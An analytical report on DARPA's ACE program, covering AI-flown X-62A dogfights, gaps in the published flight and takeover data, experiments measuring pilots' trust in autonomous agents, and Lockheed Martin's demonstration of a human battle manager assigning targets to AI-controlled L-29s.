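Hefron and Valpiani briefed reporters on 19 April 2024, two days after DARPA made the dogfights public. The reporters' accounts differed on which flights made up the total of 21. Defense News and Defense One both wrote that the X-62A made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, which would include the dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote that it had completed 21 flights before the dogfights began. In *Up to Speed*, a magazine article published that summer, Strauss (2024) wrote that the 21 flights began in September 2023 and ended with a combat demonstration in mid-April 2024.

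The total of 21 flights probably includes the dogfights. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* reports that a Defense Department update gives the dates as December 2022 to September 2023. The War Zone says the 21 flights were in three separate periods, which matches the three rounds that Defense News lists. Strauss seems to have mistaken the date of the announcement for the date of a flight.

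If ACE flew about eight times in December 2022, that leaves about 13 flights for April and September 2023 combined. The first dogfights against human pilots therefore probably took fewer than 13 flights.

The number of later flights is even less certain. Copp wrote in May 2024 that there had been "only about two dozen similar flights" since the first dogfight. If so, ACE made more flights in the eight months after September 2023 than in the whole period before, and published almost nothing about them. The figure could also be a misreported total for the whole program. DARPA confirmed that combat tests were continuing in 2024 but did not say how many there had been.

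#### 1,200 miles per hour or Mach 2?

Kohler and Defense News give a speed of 1,200 miles per hour, while Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the X-62A flew at Mach 2, or twice the speed of sound. At 20,000 feet, sound travels at about 705 mph, so Mach 2 is about 1,410 mph and 1,200 mph is about Mach 1.7. "Mach 2" looks like a loose conversion of 1,200 mph.

Neither is plausible as the speed of one aircraft in a turning fight. The radius of a level turn is:

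r = v² / (g × √(n² − 1))

Here v is the aircraft's speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and n is the g-force in the turn. At 9 g, the radius is about half a mile at 600 mph and about 2 miles at 1,200 mph. Two aircraft on opposite sides of the larger circle would be 4 miles apart, much too far for a gun fight.

Copp reported that the X-62A flew at more than 550 mph on Kendall's flight. Two aircraft flying at each other at that speed close at more than 1,100 mph, so the 1,200 mph figure is almost certainly a closing speed, as the earlier calculation of the safety pilot's reaction time assumed.

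### 2 May 2024: Kendall's flight

Kendall flew in the front seat for about an hour, with the safety pilot behind him. The ACE team had been preparing since April. The agents flew a series of test points, each part of a dogfight.

The Air Force Test Center writes that they responded to "a simulated threat", which probably means a real F-16 playing the enemy rather than another virtual opponent. Copp, one of the journalists whom the Air Force allowed to witness the flight, describes a second F-16 with a human pilot. Kendall also referred to "the hostile fighter aircraft" in a statement that FLYING quoted.

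Agents from more than one developer may have flown that day. Johns Hopkins APL's *AI-Piloted Aviation* says that algorithms from APL and other developers commanded the aircraft before and during the flight. Shield AI says it was one of the companies that took part.

Kendall later described part of the fight at a conference, according to Defense One's *AI-powered F-16 impresses ride-along SECAF in dogfight* (2024). The two aircraft chased each other in a circle, each maneuvering for a position to launch a missile. The human pilot was "very good", with 2,000 or 3,000 hours of experience, and the contest was roughly even. Kendall thought a less experienced pilot would have lost.

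This is the closest any official has come to giving a result for a fight in real aircraft. It is a passenger's impression of one flight, and Kendall is an engineer by background with a strong interest in the technology's success. Copp reports that the turns reached 5 g, well below the 9 g an F-16 can pull, so the crew may have limited the manoeuvres because of the passenger, and both the agents and the human pilot may have been capable of a harder fight.

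Copp also wrote that the aircraft came within 1,000 feet of each other. That is half the closest distance officials gave for September 2023. According to Shield AI, it is also the separation at which the crew had to stop the fight. A journalist on the ground could not have measured the distance, so the figure may be the planned limit. The Air Force has not published the measured distance.

After landing, Kendall said he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons in war, though he also said there would always be human oversight. The flight did not test the AI on that decision, because the team had chosen the opponent in advance.

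### How often did a pilot have to take over?

Officials reported no unplanned takeovers at any stage they discussed, but they worded this differently each time.

| Flights | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before the dogfights | The pilots never had to take control away from the AI | Air & Space Forces Magazine, citing Hefron |
| September 2023 dogfights | The pilots did not have to activate the safety switch | Kohler |
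| September 2023 dogfights | The two pilots aboard never had to take over flying | Defense News |
| Kendall's flight | Neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls | Air Force Test Center |

These statements are compatible, and the two about the September dogfights agree. None covers flights between October 2023 and April 2024.

The safety pilot normally flew the X-62A to its starting height and speed, so the officials also cannot have meant that pilots never took the controls. The Test Center writes that the controls remained untouched "throughout the entire test flight", which would include take-off and landing if taken literally. The officials presumably meant that no pilot had to rescue the aircraft from an agent.

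Automatic safety trips are a bigger gap because they happen without anybody pressing the switch. Kohler's statement about the switch could be true even if a trip had occurred on every flight. Hefron's statement is broader, but he might not have counted a trip as a pilot taking control away. Gray described a trip in The Air Current, but it is unclear from his account whether one of ACE's agents had caused it.

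### What DARPA and the Air Force have not released

Several basic facts about the flights are still missing from the public record:

- who won the September 2023 dogfights, or any win–loss record for the agents
- how many fights there were, since officials counted only flights, and one flight could include many fights
- how many safety trips occurred, and why
- the data behind Valpiani's statement that the agents broke no training rules, and the number of times anybody called "knock it off"
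- which developers' agents fought the crewed F-16s in September.

Officials withheld the score, citing national security, as Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reported. Hefron also argued that asking who won misses the point, because the tests were meant to show that the team could fly such agents safely. That fairly describes a first safety test. But at the same briefing, Valpiani defined trust as whether an agent achieves the objectives of a fight while complying with the norms that human pilots follow. By that definition, the score is part of the evidence about trust.

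A few remarks hint at the results. In December 2023, three months after the dogfights, Kendall said that DARPA had briefed him on fights between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. "The AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test," he said, according to DefenseScoop. He did not say whether these were real flights or simulations. Copp wrote, without giving numbers, that some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots. Brandon Tseng, Shield AI's co-founder, told The War Zone that its agent won 99.9% of engagements, but he did not say against whom, and he had a commercial interest in the agent's success.

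These claims are compatible with the "roughly even" fight that Kendall saw in May 2024, because the result of a dogfight depends heavily on where the aircraft start. Suppose an agent wins 90% of the fights in which it starts behind its opponent and 10% of those in which its opponent starts behind it. If testers start it behind its opponent in 20 of 30 fights, it will win about 19. If they do so in only 10, it will win about 11. Readers could learn little from a win rate unless DARPA also released the starting positions.

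The number of engagements in other X-62A tests has been public. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* gives the number of interceptions in HAVE HEAT, and Singletary and colleagues published the number of test points in the Guardrails flights. ACE's results may have been more sensitive because, unlike these two programs, it had an agent dogfight a human pilot.

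Later accounts have not supplied the missing information. Search's paper describes what the agents controlled and how they received their data, but gives no results from the dogfights. Shield AI published the benchmarks that its agent had to meet before flying, but not its record in the air. In July 2026, DARPA wrote that the X-62A flights had proved that an AI agent could fly a fighter in a dogfight, but gave no score. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reported that AI-enabled systems were routinely flying mock dogfights by that September.

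## How did researchers measure pilots' trust in the agents?

ACE's best-documented research on trust used L-29s, Czechoslovak two-seat jet trainers, rather than the X-62A. The University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory has two L-29s, and they flew for ACE in March 2021, according to Corridor Business Journal's *UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat*. That was 21 months before an agent first controlled the X-62A, so the researchers began measuring how pilots respond to an AI in the cockpit before any of ACE's agents had flown a full-size aircraft.

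### A person in place of the agent

The evaluation pilot, whose trust the researchers wanted to measure, sat in the back seat of the L-29 and worked on a battle-management task. A safety pilot in the front seat moved the controls. According to Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations*, the safety pilot followed control inputs generated by an AI, so that the AI appeared to be flying.

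Operator Performance Lab's *Two Instrumented Jet Aircraft* (2021) lists a 21-inch, daylight-readable touchscreen in the back seat and software called CATS, which simultaneously records the pilot's physiological signals and performance and the state of the aircraft. Researchers can use these records to check, for example, whether a pilot's heart rate rose before a hard turn or only during it.

Experiments in which a person does the work of a machine are often called "Wizard of Oz" experiments. This one had an advantage over a simulator because the evaluation pilot felt real g-forces and faced real danger.

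But the method also limits what the findings mean. Lockheed Martin's agent in the AlphaDogfight Trials sent 50 commands a second, and nobody can move a stick that fast. If the AI behind the L-29 flights worked at a similar rate, the evaluation pilots felt smoother flying than the AI commanded. The safety pilot would presumably also have refused a command that endangered the jet. The evaluation pilots knew the safety pilot was sitting in front of them, so one who calmly kept working may have trusted that person more than the AI.

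Lt. Col. Patrick Highland, an Air Force officer who had recently completed a doctorate at Iowa, said that when ACE's autonomy begins a fight, the human pilot is "putting his or her life in the hands of an AI algorithm". In the L-29, however, the pilot's safety depended on the person in the front seat.

Published descriptions of the experiments differ on whether an agent controlled the aircraft. *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) describes an autonomous agent in control. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) says the agents in its experiment "were simulated to be in control of the aircraft". The earlier experiment very probably also used a safety pilot to simulate the agent, since its paper came out two months before ACE's agents first flew the X-62A. If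 so, both experiments provide evidence about how pilots behave when an AI seems to be flying, but not about how much trust ACE's agents deserved.

### Counting takeovers

ACE's managers wanted a number they could track from flight to flight. Javorsek, the program's first manager, told Aerospace Testing International that the team recorded "time per disengagement", which he called a major metric for the program. He compared it to the miles per disengagement that developers of self-driving cars report.

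The measure is the time the AI flies divided by the number of disengagements, or times the pilot takes over. If a pilot watches ten two-minute fights and takes over four times, the result is 20 ÷ 4, or 5 minutes per disengagement.

The time between takeovers depends heavily on the conditions. A self-driving car goes further between takeovers on an empty motorway than in a city centre, and a pilot will probably take over less often when the agent is chasing an opponent from a distance than when the two aircraft are flying at each other nose to nose. A rise from 5 minutes to 10 could mean that pilots trust the agent more, or that the researchers chose easier fights.

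A longer time per disengagement is also not always better, because pilots sometimes should take over. Corridor Business Journal describes the project's goal as finding out whether pilots trusted the AI or took over from it "when appropriate". Two pilots could each take over four times in 20 minutes, one each time the AI is about to fly too close to the other aircraft and the other during four safe turns. They would have the same score, even though the first pilot's judgement is excellent and the second's is poor.

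If a pilot never takes over, the calculation would require dividing by zero, so the researchers can report only that the time was longer than the whole flight. The result would be the same whether the pilot watched closely and saw nothing wrong or had stopped watching.

### Tracking where pilots looked

Pilots rarely take over from the AI, but researchers can measure their gaze continuously. Javorsek said that the team had started to record the direction of the evaluation pilot's head and gaze. The researchers could then compare how long the pilot spent looking out of the window to check on the AI with how long they spent on the battle-management task.

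This comparison gives a version of the crosscheck ratio, which Warwick had described as a count of how often a pilot grabbed the stick. Highland and colleagues list the "cross-check ratio" separately from disengagements, so by 2022 the term probably referred to monitoring by eye.

Suppose a pilot spends 15 seconds of a one-minute fight looking outside and 45 seconds on the task. The ratio of time looking outside to time on the task is 15 ÷ 45, or about 0.33. A more anxious pilot who looks outside for 40 seconds and works on the task for 20 has a ratio of 2. Researchers can recalculate the ratio every few seconds to see whether it jumps after the AI does something strange.

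The ratio depends on sorting each glance correctly. A pilot who looks outside may be checking the AI's flying or looking for the enemy as the task requires. A pilot can also monitor the AI without looking outside, by reading the altitude and airspeed on a display.

### Nine pilots and nine scenarios

Highland and colleagues combined these measures in the main published experiment. The Test Pilot School supplied nine evaluation pilots, who took part in nine live-flight scenarios based on realistic operations. In each, they acted as mission manager while monitoring the agent that appeared to fly their aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers recorded the pilots' eye movements, their mental workload in real time and their performance on the mission manager task.

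They identified three potential indicators of trust:

- how often the pilot disengaged the autonomy
- the pilot's cross-check ratio
- the pilot's mental workload, measured during the flight.

They validated these indicators against pilots' own reports of their trust, the traditional subjective measure. Highland and colleagues describe the result as the first real-time measure of objective indicators of trust in live flight of this kind. Earlier research had mostly analysed people's own reports afterwards, and had dealt with simulated ground combat or civil aviation. Unlike a questionnaire after landing, a real-time measure could let the aircraft respond during the flight, for instance by warning a pilot who has stopped monitoring.

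Nine pilots is a small sample, though a normal one for an experiment that needs test pilots and jets. If each pilot flew all nine scenarios, the researchers had 81 runs to analyse, but nine runs by one pilot are less informative than one run by each of nine pilots, because a pilot who habitually looks outside will do so in every scenario. If the researchers compare one average per pilot, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match, to be statistically significant by the usual test. An experiment of this size can therefore detect a strong link between gaze and trust but could easily miss a moderate one.

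The participants were test pilots, who learn to fly aircraft with known faults and to judge them calmly. They may therefore monitor an AI more carefully than the squadron pilots who would eventually use it.

Highland and colleagues wrote that future work had to sort the measured trust into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust. If a pilot looks outside for only five seconds in a minute, the measurement may correctly show high trust. But whether that trust is justified depends on how well the agent is flying, which researchers cannot judge from the pilot's gaze and heart rate.

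### SoarTech's comparison of pilot and agent

SoarTech, the contractor that led the trust work in ACE's first phase, worked on that missing comparison. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021) reports that SoarTech had already measured and modelled pilots' trust, with support from Collins Aerospace, Raytheon and the Iowa laboratory.

Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, a talk by a SoarTech researcher to a defence industry conference, explains the method. It uses three probabilities, which Taylor took from a 2020 paper by Okamura and Yamada:

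- P_auto is the chance that the agent will succeed at a task.
- P_man is the chance that the pilot will succeed at it by hand.
- P_trust is the pilot's own estimate of P_auto.

A pilot over-trusts the agent when the pilot is the better flyer but thinks the agent is (P_trust > P_man > P_auto). A pilot under-trusts the agent when the agent is the better flyer but the pilot thinks otherwise (P_trust < P_man < P_auto). Taylor calls the resulting mistakes "misuse" and "disuse", respectively.

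The table gives three invented cases, in which success means winning a fight.

| | P_auto | P_man | P_trust | Pilot's choice | Expected wins in 20 fights | Expected wins with the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-trust | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 | Leaves the agent flying | 10 | 14 |
| Under-trust | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Takes over | 12 | 16 |
| Neither | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | Leaves the agent flying | 18 | 12 |

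In the over-trust case, the pilot expects the agent to win 17 fights out of 20, but it will win only 10. The pilot would win 14, so leaving the agent in control means four fewer wins. A calibration system should make this pilot more doubtful of the agent. In the under-trust case, the pilot expects the agent to win 8 fights, so he or she takes over and wins 12, but the agent would have won 16.

In the last case, the pilot underestimates the agent by 20 percentage points but still makes the right choice. Because the method is about decisions, nothing needs correcting. This is sensible in a cockpit, where a warning about a harmless misjudgement would only distract the pilot.

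The formulas also depend on pilots knowing their own ability. Suppose a pilot knows that the agent would win 70% of fights but takes over because they expect to win 80% themselves. If they actually win only 50%, they win four fewer fights in 20 than the agent would, the same loss as in the under-trust case. But P_trust is 0.70 and P_man is 0.50, so this does not count as under-trust under the formulas. The pilot's mistake is overconfidence, and telling them more about the agent might not fix it.

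A single probability of success can also hide how dangerous an agent is. An agent that wins 80% of its fights and collides with its opponent in 1% would score higher than a pilot who wins 60% and never collides. Few air forces would accept that trade in training, so safety needs to be measured separately.

#### Getting the numbers in flight

Researchers cannot stop a fight in the air to ask a pilot for a probability, so Taylor proposed estimating trust from physiological signals, such as heart rate, eye movements and skin conductance (which changes with sweat), and from behaviour, such as takeovers and attention to other tasks. These measures can show whether trust has risen or fallen, but converting them into a value such as 0.85 is much harder. Researchers would need to ask pilots for their estimates many times in training, then check that the measures still predict the answers on a new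 day.

The agent's reliability is difficult to estimate too. Taylor proposed that a third party assess it from the agent's earlier performance in similar situations. With millions of simulated fights, developers can calculate a win rate for almost any starting position, but errors in the simulator affect that rate. Results from real fights avoid those errors, but ACE flew too few of them to cover many situations.

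### Cues in the helmet display

SoarTech tried to adjust pilots' trust by showing them more about the agent. It built a virtual reality cockpit, using a headset with eye tracking, and added cues to the flight information a pilot would see in a helmet display. The cues stayed in view when the pilot turned their head. SoarTech based the design on interviews with pilots, existing cockpit displays and earlier experiments.

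Taylor describes two of those experiments. Okamura and Yamada tested four kinds of cue about the automation's quality, and each calibrated people's trust better than no cue. They advised showing a cue only when someone's trust needs correcting. In 2006, McGuirl and Sarter found that showing people a system's changing confidence in its own performance calibrated their trust better than telling them only how reliable the system was overall.

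SoarTech's display had four main cues:

1. A coloured ring was orange when the autonomy was flying and green when the pilot was.
2. A situation indicator showed whether the agent judged itself to be on the offensive, neutral or on the defensive, and which way the fight was going.
3. A win estimate gave the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. For example, "W30: 75" meant 75%.
4. A manoeuvre indicator showed the direction and strength of a turn that the agent would make in some number of seconds, with a spoken warning if the expected g-force passed a threshold.

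The ring addresses the confusion over who is flying that Hobbs and colleagues identified in their safety study. The manoeuvre indicator warns pilots of hard turns. A pilot flying by hand knows that a hard turn is coming and can tense their muscles to keep blood in the brain, but a pilot reading a screen while an agent flies would otherwise have no warning.

#### What pilots thought of them

According to Taylor's early findings, pilots found the situation indicator useful, though some wanted to see it only when the aircraft was on the defensive. This matches Okamura and Yamada's advice. The manoeuvre indicator did not fully work when pilots evaluated it, and SoarTech expected it to be more useful under the g-forces of real flight.

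The win estimate was hard to calculate, and Taylor noted that it has to be reliable to be useful. He thought it should probably combine the agent's own assessment with an outside one. An agent that has lost track of its opponent may still give itself a high chance of winning because it does not detect the problem. An outside assessor could notice that agents usually lose from that position, but would have little evidence for judging a position that no agent had faced before.

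SoarTech also depended on the companies that built the agents for much of this information, and the agents did not all provide equivalent data. An agent that chooses only the next stick movement, as Falco seems to have done, may have no predicted turn to show. A standard display would require developers to build some of these outputs into their agents from the start.

Another difficulty was that agents reassess a fight many times a second. Taylor concluded that a display has to slow these changes to a rate people can perceive. PHANG-MAN's selector, for instance, chose between specialists ten times a second, and an indicator that followed each choice could flicker too fast to read. But slowing the display also delays warnings. If a display waited for a change to last two seconds before showing it, two aircraft closing at 1,200 miles per hour would be 3,520 feet closer by the time it appeared.

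Taylor pointed out that the display itself could lower pilots' trust even if the agent flew well. He also called it "counterintuitive" that a calibration system must sometimes prompt people to trust the autonomy less. A company selling an agent might not want a display that does this, which is another reason for someone else to provide the win estimate.

These findings come from pilots' opinions of a virtual-reality prototype. In the talk, Taylor did not report a test of whether the cues brought pilots' trust closer to the agent's actual reliability.

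### An aid for dividing attention

In the most recent L-29 experiment, researchers tried to change pilots' behaviour and measured the effect. Kyle Smith of Edwards Air Force Base and Thomas Schnell, who directs the Iowa laboratory, developed an "attention calibration system" to help pilots divide their attention between monitoring the autonomy and their other tasks. An ACE contract paid for part of the work.

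Participants flew in live air combat manoeuvres while simulated agents appeared to control the aircraft. They did non-flying tasks related to the fight, with and without the attention system. Smith and Schnell measured participants' gaze direction, head position, workload, task performance and trust.

With the system on, task performance and trust both increased and mental workload fell. The improvement in performance suggests that the pilots could do more of the work that DARPA wanted to leave to people. Smith and Schnell's abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size or the number of participants, so readers can't tell from it whether the system helped enough to justify adding it to a fighter.

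The rise in trust is harder to interpret. An average increase is an improvement only if most of the pilots trusted the agent too little to begin with. Pilots may also worry less about an agent because another system will direct their attention to trouble, without thinking the agent itself is more reliable. That is reasonable if the other system is reliable, but it would leave them more exposed if both failed together.

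### Is it trust or workload?

A busy pilot can behave much like one who trusts the agent, which weakens all of the objective measures. The table lists some possible explanations for pilots' behavior.

| What researchers observe | Explanation based on trust | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot rarely looks outside | The pilot expects the agent to fly well | The other task takes all of the pilot's attention, or a hard turn makes it difficult to lift the head |
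| The pilot never takes over | The pilot is content with the agent's flying | The pilot missed a mistake, expects the safety pilot to act, or is following the test plan |
| The pilot's heart rate rises | The pilot is worried about the agent | High g-forces strain the body, or the other task has become harder |

The laboratory's instruments were originally for measuring pilots' workload and performance, not their trust. OPL (2017), a set of slides about an earlier study, describes CATS as a tool for assessing both in real time. In that study, ten inexperienced private pilots flew standard manoeuvres while doing a second task whose difficulty adapted to them. Doing worse at the second task indicated that they had less attention to spare, which is a well-established way to measure workload. For ACE, the researchers used the same kind of data as a sign of trust, which also assumes that distrust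 is what makes the pilot work harder.

In *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, a master's thesis that Schnell supervised, Thompson (2022) looked for the phases of air combat that raise or lower the human pilot's workload while an autonomous pilot is flying. The possible causes included the distance between the aircraft, their relative positions, the number of tasks the human pilot has, and the information on the display. Thompson also hoped the results would improve understanding of trust.

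Those causes make it harder to use workload as a sign of trust, because most of them change from second to second in a dogfight. When two aircraft approach each other head-on, a pilot will probably look up and their heart will probably beat faster, whether the pilot or the agent is flying. Researchers could allow for this by having the same pilot fly the same pass by hand and then with an agent, and comparing the two. They could also make the agent less reliable while keeping the fights and tasks the same. If the pilot then looks outside more often, reduced trust is the most likely reason.

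Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, used a design of this kind on the ground. Twenty-eight people, half of them military pilots, directed four uncrewed aircraft from an F-16 simulator on missions against air defences. A tablet showed a confidence score for whether each of five contacts was a real target or a decoy. Scielzo and Lin varied how many of the scores were accurate. They also increased the workload in two of the four missions by making some fishing boats hostile, so participants had to steer around them.

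Participants could rate their trust from 1 to 5 on the tablet at any time, and the scale blinked after 45 seconds to prompt them. They could also open the data from individual aircraft to check a score, much as a pilot might glance outside to check on an agent. After each mission, they filled in a workload questionnaire.

Two missions each had accurate scores for two of the five contacts, but only one had hostile boats, so a difference between them in how often people checked the scores would suggest an effect of workload. Another pair of missions both had hostile boats, but the scores were accurate for two contacts in one and all five in the other, so a difference there would suggest an effect of trust. Averages across all four missions are less useful because they would mix the effects of workload and accuracy, since seven out of ten scores were accurate in the busier missions and only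 two out of ten in the quieter ones.

Scielzo and Lin concluded that the 1-to-5 ratings were a useful indicator of trust. The simulator's metal shell interfered with the wireless wristbands that recorded physiological data, and only the pulse readings were good enough to use. Asking pilots to rate their trust is crude but more direct than inferring it from their pulse. Interrupting them every 45 seconds would be a nuisance in a dogfight, so the ratings may be best used in training, to check what a pilot's glances indicate about trust.

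### Was trust measured aboard the X-62A?

In February 2023, DARPA described a "Trust Capstone" event that the Test Pilot School had hosted the month before. The event used simulators to measure "pilot-agent alignment". DARPA did not define this term, which may refer to how far pilots agreed with the agents' decisions. DARPA planned to follow the event with trust-calibration flights in the X-62A later that year.

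DARPA has not published any trust measurements from the X-62A or confirmed that those flights took place. In the dogfights of September 2023, the pilots aboard monitored the aircraft and switched between agents. They had no battle-management task competing for their attention, so researchers could not calculate the same cross-check ratio.

The school's next known trust project used the L-29 again. Two of the Iowa jets spent thirty days at Edwards in 2024, according to Air Force Materiel Command's *USAF Test Pilot School and the Operator Performance Laboratory partner*. The Aviationist's *Two Highly Modified L-29 Jets Deploy to Edwards AFB* (2024) reports that they supported Have Fortitude, a school research project on developing trust in autonomy. The jets gathered data during simulated air-to-air engagements, and ACE was to use the images from their cameras. The X-62A is based at the same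 airfield, but the L-29s already had the instruments for this work. The laboratory still studies how pilots learn to trust AI, according to the University of Iowa College of Engineering (2026).

Edwards Air Force Base reported that the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the X-62A dogfights. This doesn't measure their trust in the agents, because a safety pilot's job is to take over when the flight becomes unsafe, whatever they think of the agent. Gray, one of ACE's safety pilots, described the agents to The Air Current as "completely unproven robots". He was willing to let them fly because he trusted the automatic safety trips that could stop them.

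## Could people direct the agents by assigning tasks instead of taking the controls?

In the trust experiments, the pilot supervised the AI and either let it fly or took over from it. DARPA's larger aim was for one pilot to command several autonomous aircraft, which requires a way to give them orders. In his 2021 talk, Javorsek quoted a prediction from a 2018 roadmap for uncrewed systems that the human's role would shift "from operator towards mission manager".

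ACE worked on this kind of command mostly in simulation. The clearest public example of a person assigning tasks to AI-controlled jets in flight is a 2024 company demonstration that was not part of ACE.

### ACE's battle-management work

DARPA planned to extend its dogfighting agents to simulated battles involving many aircraft of different types, and gave this work to Dynetics and Lockheed Martin. According to DARPA (2020), the two companies were developing a data set and a model for analysing large-force exercises, in which many aircraft practise a battle together.

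Dynetics' project became known as AlphaMosaic. Its first contract ran for 18 months, and Strout (2020) put the value of this technical area at $12.3 million. SoarTech, a subcontractor, said the plan was for a human to act as "mission commander" while uncrewed aircraft handled their own tactics. It said the agents would have to explain their actions to the pilot to earn enough trust.

By the end of this phase, the AI was also doing part of the commander's job. Shephard's *DARPA selects Dynetics for ACE programme* reports that Dynetics had demonstrated an AI that could select forces, execute tactics and plan strategy, which DARPA had originally left to the human. Dynetics' next task was to determine how human battle managers and the AI should work together so that a single pilot could command a large force.

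Dynetics has not published a list of the orders this pilot could give. Detailed orders take time, so the level of detail affects how many aircraft the pilot can direct. Suppose the pilot names a target for each aircraft, each order takes 5 seconds to decide and enter, and each aircraft needs a new order every 30 seconds. The pilot could direct at most six aircraft (30 ÷ 5), and directing all six would leave no time to fly or do anything else.

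A broader order, such as "keep enemy aircraft out of this area", would let one pilot command many more agents. But then the AI would choose which aircraft to attack, unless the pilot had to approve each choice. A pilot who approves dozens of choices a minute is unlikely to examine any of them properly. Automated planning can therefore reduce the pilot's workload by taking over the decisions that DARPA wanted to leave to people.

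ASDNews' *Dynetics Selected for the 2nd Phase of Darpa's Ace Program* (2022) reports that the second contract was worth $2.6 million over 16 months, which would have ended around mid-2023. According to Munoz (2022), this phase used small-scale flight tests with uncrewed aircraft, of the kind the wider program had originally planned, and a third phase would move to crewed flight. Shephard reported that the third phase depended on the success of the second.

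Neither Dynetics nor DARPA appears to have published results from the second phase or announced a crewed flight of AlphaMosaic. The X-62A fought crewed F-16s in September 2023, but public accounts describe a single agent and no battle-management system.

#### Two aircraft against one

ACE's agent developers took a smaller step towards team combat in 2021, when they simulated two aircraft fighting one. A commander in such a fight mainly decides how to divide the work, since there is only one enemy to target. For example, one aircraft could keep the enemy turning while the other moves into position for a shot.

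Published accounts describe the agents fighting as a team in simulations but do not mention a person assigning them roles. The simulations therefore tested cooperation between agents. A commander would need that cooperation, but it does not show that the agents could follow orders.

### The L-39 and L-29 demonstration

Lockheed Martin's advanced projects division, Skunk Works, tested giving agents orders in flight with the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory, using the laboratory's L-29s. The flights were a company effort separate from ACE, although both organisations had worked on that program. The first flights, in 2023, were sponsored within the company, according to Lockheed Martin (2023).

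The tests gradually gave the AI more control and added a human commander only at the end. The table draws on Lockheed Martin's announcements and a later account in Aerospace Testing International.

| Test | How the L-29s flew | Who commanded them | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Pilots followed the AI's cues for heading, altitude and speed by hand | A scripted virtual fighter | Locate and jam a target on the ground |
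| First test of 2024 | AI flew one L-29 | Nobody | Fight one virtual aircraft |
| Second test of 2024 | AI flew two L-29s | Nobody | Fight two virtual aircraft |
| Third test of 2024 | AI flew two L-29s | A person in an L-39 | Fight two mock enemies |

In the 2024 tests, the AI sent heading, speed and altitude commands to the aircraft's autopilot, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Demonstrates AI for Air-to-Air Tactical Intercepts* (2024). ACE's agents instead worked the equivalent of a pilot's stick, pedals and throttle. Using an autopilot gives the AI less control over the details of a turn, but a person watching can understand "turn to 270 degrees" much more easily than dozens of stick movements a second.

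#### What the battle manager could order

In November 2024, the company announced the third test, in which a "battle manager" in the back seat of the L-39, another two-seat jet trainer, sent orders from a touchscreen. Gabe Beard, who managed Skunk Works' tactical AI projects, told Aerospace Testing International that an order took the form "Hawk One engage adversary number two". Hawk One was the call sign of one of the L-29s.

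The battle manager chose only the target, while the AI flew the aircraft, could turn the radar on or off, and fired virtual missiles. With two aircraft and two enemies, there are only four ways to assign the targets, including sending both aircraft after the same one.

Lockheed Martin deliberately limited the manager to single commands. Beard acknowledged that "we are currently crawling in the way the human sends commands to the AI". None of the published examples includes an order to withdraw, protect the other L-29, wait before firing or attack from a particular direction.

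The order to engage a target also seems to have served as permission to shoot at it. Beard did not mention a separate approval when describing how the AI fired at the requested target. In June 2024, Lockheed Martin had written that humans would keep "final decision-making authority" in its AI systems. The demonstration fits that description if the final decision is the choice of target, but less well if a person is supposed to decide again just before the missile is launched, when the situation may have changed.

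Suppose the manager orders Hawk One to attack an aircraft, then learns ten seconds later that it is friendly. The manager would need to cancel the order, and the agent would have to obey even if it had already lined up a shot. Neither Lockheed Martin nor Aerospace Testing International describes a test of such a cancellation.

#### The pilots aboard

Each L-29 also carried a human pilot for safety, according to Aviation Today's *Skunk Works Partnership Demonstrates Airborne Battle Management With AI-Controlled Aircraft* (2024). The War Zone's *Skunk Works Tests See AI-Enabled L-29 Jets Fly Mock Air-To-Air Mission* points out that US aviation rules heavily restrict uncrewed flights, so having a pilot aboard also speeds up testing.

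In the test, two people in different aircraft shared the job of directing the agent. The battle manager in the L-39 gave the agent in the L-29 its task, and the pilot in the L-29 could intervene if the agent's flying became dangerous. The L-39 had its own pilot, so the battle manager did not have to fly.

This made the manager's job much easier than the one DARPA envisioned, in which a fighter pilot also commands other aircraft. Michael Atwood of General Atomics, which builds uncrewed aircraft, described trying to use a tablet while flying a jet. He said it was "really hard to fly the airplane", let alone operate its weapons and think about another aircraft. John Clark, then head of Skunk Works, said touchscreens were perhaps the quickest way to begin experiments but not necessarily the final answer. The War Zone quotes both men.

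#### What the company reported

Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Demonstrates Airborne Battle Management of AI-Controlled Aircraft* (2024) reports that the two L-29s worked together to defeat both enemies. Aviation Today writes that the enemies were also L-29s, but they may have been virtual. Aerospace Testing International reports that the third test repeated the scenario of the second, in which two live L-29s fought virtual enemies, and added an L-39 as a third aircraft.

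Miguel Morales, a technical lead for some of the demonstrations, said that the agents had to rely on sensor data that might contain errors, and that nobody had trained them to beat one particular opponent. If he is right about the sensor data, these agents had less reliable information than ACE's agents, which received exact positions on the X-62A.

The demonstration shows that a person can assign a target to an AI-controlled jet and the jet can act on it. But Lockheed Martin did not publish the number of fights, how long the agents took to respond, or whether they ever attacked the wrong aircraft. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell how reliable the method was. Lockheed Martin also hopes to sell such technology, so it had a reason to announce a success and leave out any failures.

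#### Why orders are harder in a dogfight

A touchscreen order suits a long-range fight better than a dogfight. Two aircraft that start 20 miles apart and close at 1,200 mph meet in 60 seconds, so a commander who needs 5 seconds to send an order has 55 seconds left. If they started 2 miles apart, they would meet in 6 seconds, only 1 second after the order was sent.

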